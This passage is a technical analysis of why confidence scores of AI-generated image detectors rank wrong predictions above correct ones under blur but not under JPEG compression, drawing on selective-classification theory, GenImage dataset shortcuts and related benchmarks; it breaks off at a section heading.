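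In the weighted pool, the ResNet50 had an error rate of 0.3618 and an AURC of 0.3563. The Swin-T's figures were 0.3393 and 0.3347. Both risk-coverage curves were nearly flat. A random score's AURC would have a standard error of roughly 0.005 in this pool, so both AURCs could be slightly below the error rates by chance.

This happened even though MSP ranked well on two of the six shifted sets and nearly all the in-distribution images were classified correctly. If the ResNet50's most confident predictions had all come from the in-distribution and unseen-subject sets, its selective risk would have been about 5% at a coverage of 29%. But MSP doesn't indicate which set an image came from, so a blurred image with a confidence of 0.99 is accepted before a compressed one with a confidence of 0.90, even if high confidence goes with being right only among the compressed images.

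Four invented predictions show how the groups can cancel:

| Image | Confidence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred 1 | 0.99 | wrong |
| Blurred 2 | 0.90 | correct |
| Compressed 1 | 0.80 | correct |
| Compressed 2 | 0.60 | wrong |

The compressed pair has an AURC of 0.25 because its correct prediction has higher confidence than its error. The blurred pair is in the reverse order and has an AURC of 0.75. When the pairs are pooled, each correct prediction has higher confidence than one error and lower confidence than the other, so the failure AUROC is exactly 0.5. The pooled AURC is 0.583, above the two pairs' average of 0.5, because the blurred error has the highest confidence. If the blurred images had confidences of 0.58 and 0.52 instead, the failure AUROC would still be 0.5, but the pooled AURC would be 0.417.

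Differences in overall confidence between the seven sets made the pooled ranking worse. If the confidences in all seven sets had the same distribution, every threshold would accept the same share of each set, and the pooled AURC would equal the average of the seven separate AURCs. The in-distribution AURC isn't reported, but even with the worst possible value, that average would be at most 0.33 for the ResNet50 and 0.28 for the Swin-T. The published pooled AURCs were higher, at 0.36 and 0.33. Pooling therefore moved wrong answers up the ranking, as one would expect if a set with many confident errors had unusually high confidences overall. That set is probably blur, but the paper doesn't give the confidences for each set separately.

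Averaging over different sources can hide a reversal in other detectors too. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested scores that involve no classifier training on 1,500 images derived from GenImage. One score measures how much a network's description of an image changes when someone adds noise to the image. Across all generators, it separated synthetic from real images with an AUROC of 0.69. For individual generators, the AUROC ranged from 0.93 for BigGAN to 0.41 for a version of Stable Diffusion, where the score ranked real images as more likely to be synthetic than the synthetic ones more often than not. These AUROCs compare synthetic with real images instead of correct with wrong predictions.

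An even mixture is also arbitrary. It assumes that adversarially altered images are as common as ordinary ones. The ResNet50's error rate is close to 50% in five of the mixture's seven parts, but a service that receives mostly familiar images would have a much lower overall error rate. The harm from a small share of blurred images would depend on how many of them have confidences near the top, which the published averages don't show.

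### How far the result can be trusted

The paper is a preprint from May 2026. Seidman works at Reality Defender, where Zheng did the research as an intern. The company supplies tools for detecting AI-generated content to businesses, governments and platforms, according to the World Economic Forum's *Reality Defender* profile, and it lists the paper among its research. The paper also proposes a repair, a confidence score that draws on the network's earlier layers, and a bad result for MSP makes any repair look better. But Zheng and Seidman also published the JPEG results, where MSP did well and left the repair little to improve. The company won't release its code, but GenImage is public and the paper describes the shifts in enough detail for others to recreate them.

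The paper doesn't include confusion matrices, so readers can't see how many real and how many synthetic images each detector got wrong. In a test set that is half real and half synthetic, an error rate of 49.5% could mean that the detector called almost every blurred image "real", called almost every one "synthetic", or made many mistakes in both directions. Each possibility would need a different explanation for the inversion. The paper also doesn't report the in-distribution AURC, but this matters less because the good ranking on unseen subjects suggests that MSP also worked on familiar images.

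All the images come from one collection, GenImage. Zhou and Wang point out that its real photographs were originally JPEG files, while its synthetic images are in PNG, a format that doesn't discard detail. A detector can therefore learn to treat traces of compression as a sign of a real photograph. When Zhou and Wang re-encoded every image as a high-quality JPEG before testing, their scores on otherwise unaltered images barely changed, but the measured effect of further compression was different. Some of the contrast between blur and JPEG could come from these file formats, and repeating the experiment on uniformly encoded images would show how much.

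The blur was also strong, with σ never below 3, so we can't tell from this experiment whether mild blur inverts the ranking or at what σ the inversion begins. Some detectors also keep most of their accuracy on blurred images. *DailyBench* (2026), a benchmark of newer generators, includes tests at σ values of 1, 3 and 5. At 5, several competitive detectors lost more than 10% of their accuracy, while one called FPD performed nearly as well as it did under mild blur. The accuracy of Zheng and Seidman's detectors fell from about 98% to 50.5%. Training may explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues describe an older detector, CNNSpot, whose developers blurred half of its training images with a σ of up to 3. A detector trained on blurred images might not invert its ranking on them.

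No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment as of October 2026, though other work supports parts of it. Researchers using GenImage usually train on images from one generator and test on the others, as *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) explains. In such a test, Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ADM images and got accuracies of 53% to 59% on the four generators that Zheng and Seidman later used as unseen ones. A version trained on BigGAN images got 49.9% on all four. The 51.5% accuracy of Zheng and Seidman's ResNet50 on these generators is therefore unsurprising, but the earlier results can't be used to check how their model ranked its errors.

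*Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025), by a different group, tested several uncertainty scores for deciding when the same kind of detector should abstain. The scores worked well on in-distribution images, but under dataset shift they rejected many correct "synthetic" predictions and accepted a significant number of wrong ones. This shows that ranking quality fell under shift, but not that errors ranked above correct answers.

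## How can a wrong prediction get more confidence than a correct one?

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a two-class detector depends on how far an image lies from the decision boundary, whichever side it is on. A wrong prediction therefore gets more confidence than a correct one whenever its image lies further from the boundary. The ranking as a whole inverts when this happens in most pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. That can happen because the classifier is wrong about most of the inputs. It can also happen when the classifier is right half the time, if it gives nearly every input the same answer and its underlying score puts the two classes in the wrong order.

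### Correct and wrong predictions on one line

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied this with signed margins. A signed margin is the confidence in a prediction, made negative if the prediction is wrong. With two classes, they use half the logit gap as the confidence, which ranks predictions in the same order as MSP. An image with a logit gap of 1.5 (an MSP of 0.82) has a margin of 0.75 if the prediction is correct and −0.75 if it is wrong.

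A threshold t removes every prediction whose margin M lies between −t and t. The correct predictions above t and the wrong ones below −t remain, so the selective accuracy is

P(M > t) / P(|M| > t)

Among predictions with confidence s, the share that are correct is f(s) / (f(s) + f(−s)), where f is the density of the margins. If that share falls as s rises, the least confident predictions are the most likely to be right, and raising the threshold discards them first.

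### When the classifier is wrong more than half the time

Suppose the margins have a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Dividing the density at s by the density at −s gives the odds that a prediction with confidence s is correct:

odds = exp(2ms/σ²)

This formula follows from the normal density, though it does not appear in Jones and colleagues' paper. If m is positive, the odds that a prediction is correct rise with confidence. If m is zero, the odds are even at every confidence level. If m is negative, the odds fall as confidence rises, so selective accuracy falls as the threshold goes up.

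For example, take m = −0.5 and σ = 1. A prediction with a confidence of 1 is right 27% of the time, and one with a confidence of 2 only 12% of the time. Selective accuracy falls accordingly:

| Threshold t | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 1 | 38% | 18% |
| 2 | 7% | 8.5% |

The failure AUROC is about 0.34.

The formula also shows how inversion differs from overconfidence. When half the gap between the two logits is s, a calibrated classifier would be right with odds of exp(2s), which requires m = σ². If m is between 0 and σ², the classifier is overconfident but still ranks its predictions correctly. The ranking inverts only when m is negative. A shift that steadily lowered m would therefore spoil the calibration well before it inverted the ranking.

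Jones and colleagues proved a theorem that covers many other distributions. It assumes that the margin distribution has a density symmetric about its mean μ and is "left-log-concave", which means that the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function F is concave up to μ. Under these conditions, as the threshold rises, selective accuracy never falls if accuracy at full coverage is at least 50%, and never rises if it is below 50%. Normal and uniform distributions meet the conditions, as does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, even if it has two peaks.

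The proof compares how quickly raising the threshold t removes correct and wrong predictions. A small increase removes correct predictions at a relative rate of f(t)/(1 − F(t)) and wrong ones at a relative rate of f(−t)/F(−t). Accuracy rises if the wrong ones disappear faster. Because f is symmetric about μ, the rate for correct predictions equals f/F at 2μ − t, while the rate for wrong ones is f/F at −t. Log-concavity makes f/F decreasing. If μ is negative, 2μ − t is less than −t, so correct predictions disappear faster and accuracy falls. Thresholds smaller than |μ| need a separate step, because log-concavity holds only up to μ.

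### Evidence from groups of inputs

The theorem came out of experiments on five datasets in which some feature usually occurs with a label but doesn't determine it. Jones and colleagues divided the inputs into groups by label and feature, trained ordinary classifiers without using the groups, and measured selective accuracy in each group.

The clearest inversion was in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair, which is more common among the women in the collection. Blond men made up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images and were typically the group with the lowest accuracy. Accuracy in the worst group was below 50% when the classifier answered for every photograph, and it fell further as the classifier abstained more, although average accuracy improved. A plausible reason is that the classifier treated signs of gender as evidence about hair colour.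 If so, it would be more confident in its wrong answer when a blond man looked more typically male.

Jones and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much a prediction varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. As with MSP, accuracy in the worst CelebA group tended to fall as coverage decreased.

In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group's accuracy started above 50% and rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage dropped from 100% to 50%. Over the same range, the second-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%. Abstaining helped both groups but widened the gap between them.

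A group with accuracy above 50% could still lose accuracy as coverage fell. This happened in two other datasets, one of birds photographed against misleading backgrounds and one of chest X-rays in which a medical device could reveal the diagnosis. In both, the worst group's accuracy was above 50% at full coverage, rose at first as coverage fell, and then declined. The margins were skewed to the left, with a longer tail of confident errors than a symmetric distribution would have. Jones and colleagues showed that, at least for a broad family of skewed distributions, accuracy that is rising as coverage falls keeps rising if the skew is to the right, and accuracy that is falling keeps falling if the skew is to the left. They left open cases like these, where accuracy starts above 50% but the margins are skewed to the left.

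They then retrained the classifiers to minimise the loss of whichever group had the highest loss. This made accuracy more equal across groups, and accuracy in the worst group now generally rose as coverage fell. The result supports their account, but it doesn't isolate the role of accuracy, because retraining also made the groups' margin distributions more similar in shape. Some of the remaining confident errors came from wrong labels, which affected 17 of the 20 most confident examples in two MultiNLI groups whose accuracy dropped at very low coverage.

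A classifier can also have low accuracy without inversion. With 100 classes, for example, it could be wrong 60% of the time and still give every error less confidence than any correct answer. The theorem excludes this case by requiring symmetric margins.

### Why low accuracy does not explain the blur result

On blurred images, Zheng and Seidman's detectors were right 50.5% of the time. If their margins had a single normal distribution, its mean would be 0.0125 standard deviations above zero. Abstaining on the least confident nine images out of ten would then raise the accuracy only to about 51.3%. The risk-coverage curve would be almost flat, with an AURC just below 0.495, but the measured AURCs were 0.73 and 0.65. The same assumption would also give a nearly flat curve under JPEG compression, where MSP did well at ranking correct answers above errors.

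If the margins are exactly symmetric about zero, there are as many correct predictions as wrong ones at every level of confidence, so the selective accuracy is 50% at any threshold, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The blur result requires about as many correct predictions as wrong ones, with the wrong ones having margins further from zero. A distribution with two humps can meet both conditions, for example with half of the margins around 2 and the other half around −2.5. A detector produces such a distribution if it gives every image the same answer, because it is then right on every image of one class and wrong on every image of the other.

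### When every image gets the same answer

In prediction collapse, a classifier assigns almost every shifted input to the same class. To see how this affects the ranking, we can define a detector's raw score as the logit for "real" minus the logit for "synthetic". The detector answers "real" when the raw score is positive and "synthetic" when it is negative. The logit gap is the absolute value of the raw score.

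Among familiar images, most real ones have positive raw scores and most synthetic ones have negative raw scores. Dropping the sign leaves only the distance from zero, so clear examples of both classes have large logit gaps and get high confidence. Images with scores near zero, where most of the mistakes are, get low confidence.

Now suppose a shift moves all the raw scores above zero. The detector answers "real" every time, so the correct predictions are the real images and the wrong predictions are the synthetic ones. There are no negative scores left to fold, and the logit gap is simply the raw score. It follows that

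failure AUROC = P(a random real image has a higher raw score than a random synthetic one)

The right-hand side is the AUROC of the raw score, which measures how well the score separates real from synthetic images. If all the raw scores are negative instead, the detector labels every image synthetic, so its correct predictions are those for the synthetic images, and the same equation holds. Zheng and Seidman don't give this result, but it follows from the definitions.

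After a complete collapse, the ranking is inverted exactly when the shift has reversed the raw score, so that synthetic images tend to score as more "real" than real ones. If real images still tend to have higher raw scores, MSP will rank correct predictions above errors, even though the detector gives every image the same label.

Accuracy can't distinguish these two cases, because it depends only on whether each raw score is above or below zero. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) makes the related point that a model's outputs can shift so far between two datasets that the old decision threshold no longer suits them, even though the AUROC stays the same.

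If a shift puts both classes on the same side of the boundary in the wrong order, the ranking should be inverted and the accuracy should be about 50%. If the shift instead reversed the raw score without collapsing the predictions into one class, most real images would have negative scores and most synthetic ones positive scores, so the accuracy would be far below 50%.

*Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the classes can end up on the same side of the decision boundary. The researchers tested CNNSpot on synthetic images from three unfamiliar sources. The images' logits had moved as a group towards "real", and many had crossed the boundary. Yang and colleagues suspect that detectors learn to look for superficial traces left by the generators in the training data, and default to "real" when those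 traces are missing.

If the synthetic images' scores for the "real" class cross the decision boundary but stay below those of the real images, the detector labels every image real but still gives its correct answers more confidence than its errors. If the synthetic images score higher than the real ones, the errors get more confidence. This explanation fits unfamiliar generators better than blur, because blur also changes the real images and can shift their scores.

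### Equal accuracy, opposite rankings

The following invented example shows both outcomes. A test set is half real and half synthetic, and the detector calls practically every image real. The logit gaps of the real images have a normal distribution with mean 4, those of the synthetic images have one with mean 5, and both standard deviations are 1. The difference between two random gaps, one from each class, has a standard deviation of √2, so

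failure AUROC = Φ((4 − 5)/√2) ≈ 0.24

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the means are swapped, so that the real images have the larger gaps, the failure AUROC is 0.76.

The selective risk at a given threshold is the share of synthetic images among all images whose gaps exceed that threshold. For example, half the synthetic images but only 15.9% of the real ones have gaps above 5, so the risk at that threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.159), or 76%.

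| Threshold on the logit gap | Equivalent MSP | Coverage | Risk if synthetic images have the larger gaps | Risk if real images have the larger gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 67% | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 33% | 76% | 24% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 9% | 87% | 13% |

The two versions have the same accuracy and the same distribution of confidence, so an operator without labels could not tell them apart. Yet raising the threshold is harmful in one and useful in the other. Blur and JPEG compression show the same contrast.

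The calculated AURCs are also realistic. The inverted version gives about 0.70, which is between the measured values for the two detectors under blur. Swapping the means gives about 0.30, and placing them two standard deviations apart instead of one would lower this to 0.20, close to the measured values under JPEG compression. These calculations show only that moderate differences between the classes are enough to produce such results, not that the detectors' logit gaps had these distributions.

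Jones and colleagues' theorem technically covers the example too, because the margins, which are half the logit gaps, form two equal humps that are symmetric about −0.25 in the inverted version and 0.25 in the other. Accuracy at full coverage is 49.998% in the inverted version and 50.002% in the other, so the theorem gives the right direction in both. But telling those accuracies apart would take more than a billion labelled images. After a collapse, the direction depends on how far the two humps lie from zero, which is almost impossible to infer from overall accuracy.

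### Inversion without high confidence

A detector can have an inverted ranking even when its confidence is low on every image. The logit gaps in the example are large, but if every gap were ten times smaller, the average real image would have an MSP of 0.60 and the average synthetic image would have one of 0.62. The order would not change, so the failure AUROC would still be 0.24.

Some evidence suggests that networks become less confident as inputs become less familiar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) compared networks' outputs on eight datasets with various shifts. The outputs generally moved closer to a constant as the test inputs moved further from the training data. That constant was often near the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal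 to its share of the training data.

Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the size of the network's activations. Unfamiliar inputs tended to produce smaller activations in the later layers, so the outputs depended more on the network's biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. They found exceptions, including adversarial images, and don't claim to know exactly when the effect occurs.

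Such a drift could cause a collapse if the constant lies slightly on the "real" side of the boundary and the outputs for blurred images vary little around it, because the detector will then label nearly all of them "real". For a detector trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic images, though, the constant should correspond to an MSP near 0.5, so this mechanism would not explain highly confident errors. It also doesn't determine which class has the higher raw scores when the remaining differences are small, so it can't explain on its own why the order reversed.

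*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses a similar collapse in classifiers for tabular data, where predictions under shift converge on one fixed set of class probabilities. Its proof links the drop in average confidence to the loss of accuracy by assuming that the confidence in the constant answer matches how common that class is in the shifted data. If half the test set were real, the MSP would have to be about 0.5. A detector that collapsed with an MSP of 0.99 would violate this assumption, and its confidence would give little warning of the lost accuracy.

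### Did the detectors really collapse?

The collapse is inferred from error rates near 50%, and Zheng and Seidman don't report it. Those rates are weak evidence by themselves. In a balanced test set, a detector that answered "real" for 100% of the real images and 99% of the synthetic ones would have a 49.5% error rate, and so would one that answered "real" for 51% of the real images and 50% of the synthetic ones.

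Both patterns occur among other detectors. *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains* (2025) gives separate accuracies for the two classes on Chameleon, a collection of test images. The last column below is calculated from those accuracies.

| Detector | Real images correct | Synthetic images correct | Average (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99.9% | 6.1% | 53.0% |
| DNF | 100% | 6.3% | 53.1% |
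| UNIFD, original weights | 97.9% | 3.6% | 50.8% |
| BiLoRA, original weights | 62.7% | 34.4% | 48.5% |

The first three detectors labelled nearly everything real. BiLoRA had a similar average but made many mistakes on both real and synthetic images. *TextFake* (2026), a benchmark of images containing text, found that specialised detectors were strongly biased towards "real". One of them was right on 99.6% of the authentic images but missed many of the synthetic ones. These detectors therefore often fail by labelling synthetic images real, but none of these tests used blur.

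The inversion is stronger evidence than the error rate. Suppose the raw scores of each class are normally distributed with the same spread, and the synthetic mean is one standard deviation closer to "real" than the real mean, as in the example above. This reversal pushes the error rate well above 50% unless nearly all the scores from both classes fall on the same side of the decision boundary. For the error rate to be only 52%, the detector would have to assign the same label to about 96% of one class and almost all of the other.

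When the spreads differ, a less complete collapse can produce the inversion. If the raw scores are normally distributed and accuracy is exactly 50%, the failure AUROC is at least the share of images that get the less common answer. The ResNet50's failure AUROC under blur was at most 0.30, so at least 70% of the blurred images would have received the same answer. The Swin-T's was at most 0.45, so its minimum is 55%. Both minimums depend on the scores being normal. With other distributions, the ranking could be inverted without any collapse if the detector gave high confidence to wrong answers on some images of each class and low confidence to correct answers on the rest.

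Both detectors also had the same error rate on blurred images. This would be likely if they predicted the same class for nearly every image, because both error rates would then be close to the share of the other class in the test set. The match could also be a coincidence, especially since the detectors were trained on the same images and may have misclassified many of the same test images.

The link between the failure AUROC and the raw score holds even when the collapse is only partial. If a detector labeled 95% of the images in each class "real", about 90% of the pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction would still contain a real image and a synthetic image, both labeled "real". In those pairs, the correct prediction has higher confidence only if the real image has the higher raw score.

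## Why might blur reverse the order when compression does not?

Zheng and Seidman's detectors were right about half the time on both blurred and compressed images, but only blur inverted the ranking. If the detectors gave nearly every image the same label in both cases, blur must have reversed the order of the raw scores and compression must have preserved it. Zheng and Seidman don't investigate why. The possible causes depend on which traces the detectors used and how blur and compression each change those traces.

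### What a detector can use

Image generators repeatedly enlarge small grids of numbers, which leaves regular patterns a few pixels wide. In images from generative adversarial networks such as BigGAN, these patterns appear as a grid in the frequency spectrum, which measures how strongly an image varies at each spacing. Diffusion models such as ADM match the spectra of photographs more closely, and the traces they leave differ more from one generator to the next, according to the research reviewed in *Fake or JPEG?*.

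An image's size can also reveal whether it was generated. BigGAN's images in GenImage are 128 pixels wide and ADM's are 256, while most of the photographs measure around 450. A network with a 224-pixel input therefore receives enlarged BigGAN images, slightly reduced ADM images and photographs reduced to about half their size. Each resizing changes the fine detail differently.

File format is another clue, because GenImage's photographs are JPEGs and its synthetic images are lossless PNGs. A network trained only on the labels "real" and "synthetic" can use any mixture of these clues, and nobody has established which ones Zheng and Seidman's detectors used.

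### What blur and compression do to fine detail

Gaussian blur weakens every pattern by a factor that depends only on its spacing. If a pattern repeats every P pixels, a blur with standard deviation σ multiplies its strength by

exp(−2π²σ²/P²)

| Pattern repeats every | Strength left at σ = 3 | Strength left at σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0.0015% | practically none |
| 8 pixels | 6% | 0.04% |
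| 16 pixels | 50% | 15% |
| 32 pixels | 84% | 62% |

At the blur strengths that Zheng and Seidman used, the finest patterns become so weak that rounding to whole brightness levels removes them, and only broad shapes and shading remain.

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and represents each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a fixed step. In the common implementation, the step for the finest brightness pattern is 8 at quality 96, about 60 at quality 70 and about 165 at quality 30. Any pattern weaker than half its step disappears, but a strong one remains, with a rounding error. Compression can therefore erase faint texture while keeping sharp edges, whereas blur weakens both.

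Compression also adds a faint grid with 8-pixel spacing, because it rounds each block separately and neighbouring blocks no longer match at their borders. *FAIR* (2026), which tested detectors on compressed GenImage images, attributes one detector's poor result at a quality of 50 to these block artifacts.

Blur and compression both remove fine detail, which *DailyBench* gives as the reason they reduce detectors' accuracy. The loss of detail alone therefore can't explain why they had opposite effects on the ranking. Blur also isn't always the more harmful of the two. In *TextRich* (2026), a benchmark of images containing text, JPEG compression reduced the accuracy of a detector called NPR the most, while blur hardly changed it.

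### How GenImage teaches detectors to recognise JPEG

In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues trained a separate ResNet50 detector for each of GenImage's eight generators and tested each detector on compressed images from all eight. Accuracy dropped sharply even at a JPEG quality of 95, where compression is barely visible. The detectors still recognised photographs, but they labelled many compressed synthetic images "real". The BigGAN detector labelled every image compressed at 95 "real".

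Signs of compression by themselves made the detector trained on Midjourney images more likely to label a photograph "real". The researchers tested this by compressing a set of uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no generator traces for compression to destroy. The detector labelled 80.5% of them "real" before compression, 94.8% after compression at a quality of 95, and 100% at a quality of 60.

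They then retrained the detectors using only photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and synthetic images compressed to the same quality. Average accuracy over all pairs of training and test generators improved:

| Quality of the test images | Original training | Format-matched training |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

Matching the formats reduced the problem but did not remove it, so compression probably also destroys some useful traces. In a further experiment, the researchers also matched image sizes by training on three generators whose images were about as large as the photographs. Compared with ordinary training, average accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points for a ResNet50 and 11.7 for a Swin-T, the two architectures Zheng and Seidman used.

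Zheng and Seidman don't mention matching formats or sizes, so their detectors may have learned the same shortcut. That would explain why accuracy fell to about 52% on compressed images, because compression would have made the synthetic images look like photographs. The shortcut alone wouldn't explain why compression didn't reverse the order. But the photographs were compressed twice and the synthetic images only once, which leaves slightly different traces, and some of the generators' own traces may also have survived.

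Image size may also have helped. If Zheng and Seidman compressed the images before resizing them to 224 pixels, the lines of the 8-pixel compression grid would end up about 4 pixels apart in a typical photograph, 7 in an ADM image and 14 in a BigGAN image, so the grid would carry information about the source. Zhou and Wang showed that compression can make BigGAN images easier to recognise. They gave all images the same format, then scored how well an existing network could reconstruct each one. Compression to a quality of 50 raised the AUROC for BigGAN from 0.88 to 0.98. They think this happens because of how compression interacts with BigGAN's enlarged, low-resolution images. Their score involved no classifier training, though, so a trained detector may behave differently.

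### Do detectors' scores really reverse?

If a detector's accuracy is 50% but the AUROC of its raw score is well above 0.5, the threshold is probably misplaced. If the AUROC is below 0.5, the raw score has reversed. Howard (2026) points out in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that a reversed score still contains information about the classes, unlike one whose AUROC is 0.5 because the two classes' scores overlap completely.

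Misplaced thresholds are easy to find. On *REALIS* (2026), a collection of difficult test images, the detector LASTED had an AUROC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the synthetic images, because almost all images of both classes scored below its threshold. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.90 but an accuracy of 58.7% for its detector, FOX, on images from Adobe's Firefly.

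Reversals also happen in trained detectors. Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared images from each of 14 generators with the same 5,000 photographs. A detector called PatchCraft had an AUROC of 0.96 on one version of Stable Diffusion but 0.29 on DALL-E 3. The photographs were the same, so the reversal must have come from the synthetic images.

There is much less evidence about blur, because most robustness tests report only accuracy. In *AIGI-26* (2026), a benchmark of recent generators, blur reduced the accuracy of the detector MAFDNet from about 88% to 60% at a σ of 1 and to near chance at a σ of 2. Either a misplaced threshold or a reversal could explain those numbers. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured AUROC under increasing blur and compression, but published the results only as curves. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Boulila, Qu and Li, 2026)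 ranked competition entries by AUROC on a mixture of unaltered images and images with 36 kinds of transformation. A pooled score can hide a reversal under one kind of transformation.

In Zhou and Wang's compression tests, every score kept an overall AUROC above 0.5 at qualities of 70 and 50, which are within the range that Zheng and Seidman used. Zhou and Wang didn't test blur.

### Three candidate explanations

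**A cue vanishes.** Blur may erase the traces that distinguished the classes and leave nothing in their place. The raw scores of real and synthetic images would then overlap, and the risk-coverage curve would be flat at about 50%. The measured curve instead rose steeply as coverage fell. The low-resolution images are also evidence against this explanation, because MSP was still somewhat useful on them even though shrinking had removed fine detail.

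Blur may reverse the order because a feature that used to be stronger in synthetic images becomes stronger in photographs. Zhou and Wang's noise-based score reversed in this way as the noise increased. They expected a network's description of an image to stay more similar under noise if the image was a photograph. With very weak noise, the average similarity was 0.9952 for photographs and 0.9948 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. With strong noise, it was 0.39 for photographs and 0.65 for the synthetic images, and the AUROC fell to 0.15. The strength of the noise alone caused the reversal, since the images and the network stayed the same.

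Processing may move all the raw scores for both classes in the same direction without changing their order. The detector then gives every image the same answer, but raising the confidence threshold still removes errors first. This explanation fits the JPEG results well.

These effects can also combine. In a test set with equal numbers of real and synthetic images, they predict:

| Explanation | Detector's AUROC | Accuracy | Selective risk as coverage falls |
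|---|---|---|---|
| The cue vanishes | about 0.5 | about 50% | stays flat |
| The cue changes sign | below 0.5 | usually well below 50% | rises |
| Both classes shift together | above 0.5 | about 50% | falls |
| The cue changes sign and both classes shift | below 0.5 | about 50% | rises |

The last combination fits the blur results best, and differences in image size could produce it. If Zheng and Seidman blurred the images before resizing them to 224 pixels, a σ of 3 to 5 would become 1.5 to 2.5 in a typical photograph, 2.6 to 4.4 in an ADM image and 5.3 to 8.8 in a BigGAN image. The synthetic images would then reach the network with less fine detail than the photographs.

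Suppose a detector measures the strength of some fine pattern and answers "synthetic" when it exceeds 2. The following numbers are invented:

| Images | Strength in a photograph | Strength in a synthetic image | Answers | Distance from the cutoff (photograph, synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.0 | 3.0 | both correct | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Compressed | 0.8 | 1.5 | "real" for both | 1.2, 0.5 |
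| Blurred | 0.5 | 0.3 | "real" for both | 1.5, 1.7 |

Compression weakens the pattern but leaves it stronger in the synthetic image than in the photograph, so the correct answer has the higher confidence. Blur removes half of the pattern from the photograph and nine-tenths from the synthetic image. The synthetic image then looks more "real" than the photograph, so the error has the higher confidence. The low-resolution test would not have this effect, because it makes all the images a similar size before they reach the network.

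This account requires the detectors to label blurred images "real", but there are hints that blur can push other detectors towards "synthetic". Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution*, found that slight compression made most existing detectors label synthetic images "real", while stronger blur increased the share labelled correctly. Giakoumoglou and colleagues show a real photograph of a cyclist that FOX labelled synthetic after mistaking motion blur for artificially smooth skin. If Zheng and Seidman's detectors also treated smoothness as a sign of a synthetic image, the extra blur in the synthetic images would have kept the order correct, and something else would have to explain the inversion.

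### Measurements that would decide

A confusion matrix, which counts the answers separately for real and synthetic images, would show whether the detectors collapsed and onto which class.

Histograms of the raw scores by true class would be even more informative. Zheng and Seidman's histograms separate correct from wrong predictions, so they don't show which class moved. Plotting each class separately, as Yang and colleagues did for CNNSpot, would show whether the blurred classes overlap, keep their order or reverse it. The plot should also separate ADM from BigGAN, because their different sizes might give them different scores. All of this requires only the labels and the logits that the detectors have already produced.

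Swapping the order of blurring and resizing would test the explanation based on size. If the inversion disappeared when every image had the same blur at the network's input, unequal blurring would be the likely cause. This test doesn't require retraining either.

Testing the format explanation requires training the same architectures on images with matched formats and sizes, then repeating the blur test, because re-encoding the test images can't remove a rule that a detector has already learned. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) describes a version of GenImage that could serve as the test set, with 5,000 real images and 5,000 synthetic ones compressed to a similar quality. If the retrained detectors still ranked their errors above their correct answers, the difference in file formats could not be the main cause.

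Finally, a sweep over blur strength would show how the reversal develops. As σ increases, the AUROC should fall to 0.5 and stay there if the cue vanishes, but drop below 0.5 if the cue changes sign. If both classes shift together, accuracy should fall while the AUROC stays high. MAFDNet lost most of its advantage over chance by a σ of 1, so the sweep should include small steps below that value.

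## Do other logit scores or recalibration repair the ranking?

An operator can replace the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with another score computed from the same logits, or recalibrate it, without retraining the detector. With two classes, neither change helps much, because four common alternatives always rank images in the same order as MSP, and so does temperature scaling, the most widely used recalibration. With more classes, either change can reorder the predictions and sometimes improve a weak ranking considerably.

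### The alternatives

Let z₁ and z₂ be the largest and second-largest logits, and p₁ and p₂ their softmax values. In the table's right-hand column, g is the logit gap and M is the MSP. Zheng and Seidman tested MSP and the next five scores in the table. Liang and colleagues included the last score, energy, in their comparisons.

| Score | Definition | Value with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | p₁ | M = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) |
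| Softmax margin | p₁ − p₂ | 2M − 1 |
| Logit margin | z₁ − z₂ | g |
| Negative entropy | sum of pₖ ln pₖ | M ln M + (1 − M) ln(1 − M) |
| Negative Gini index | sum of pₖ², minus 1 | −2M(1 − M) |
| Max logit | z₁ | mean of the two logits + g/2 |
| Energy | ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …) | z₁ − ln M |

Entropy measures how evenly the softmax values are spread over the classes. The Gini index is the probability that two classes drawn at random, using the softmax values as probabilities, are different. Both are high when the classifier is uncertain, so the confidence scores use their negatives.

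### Why five scores give one ranking

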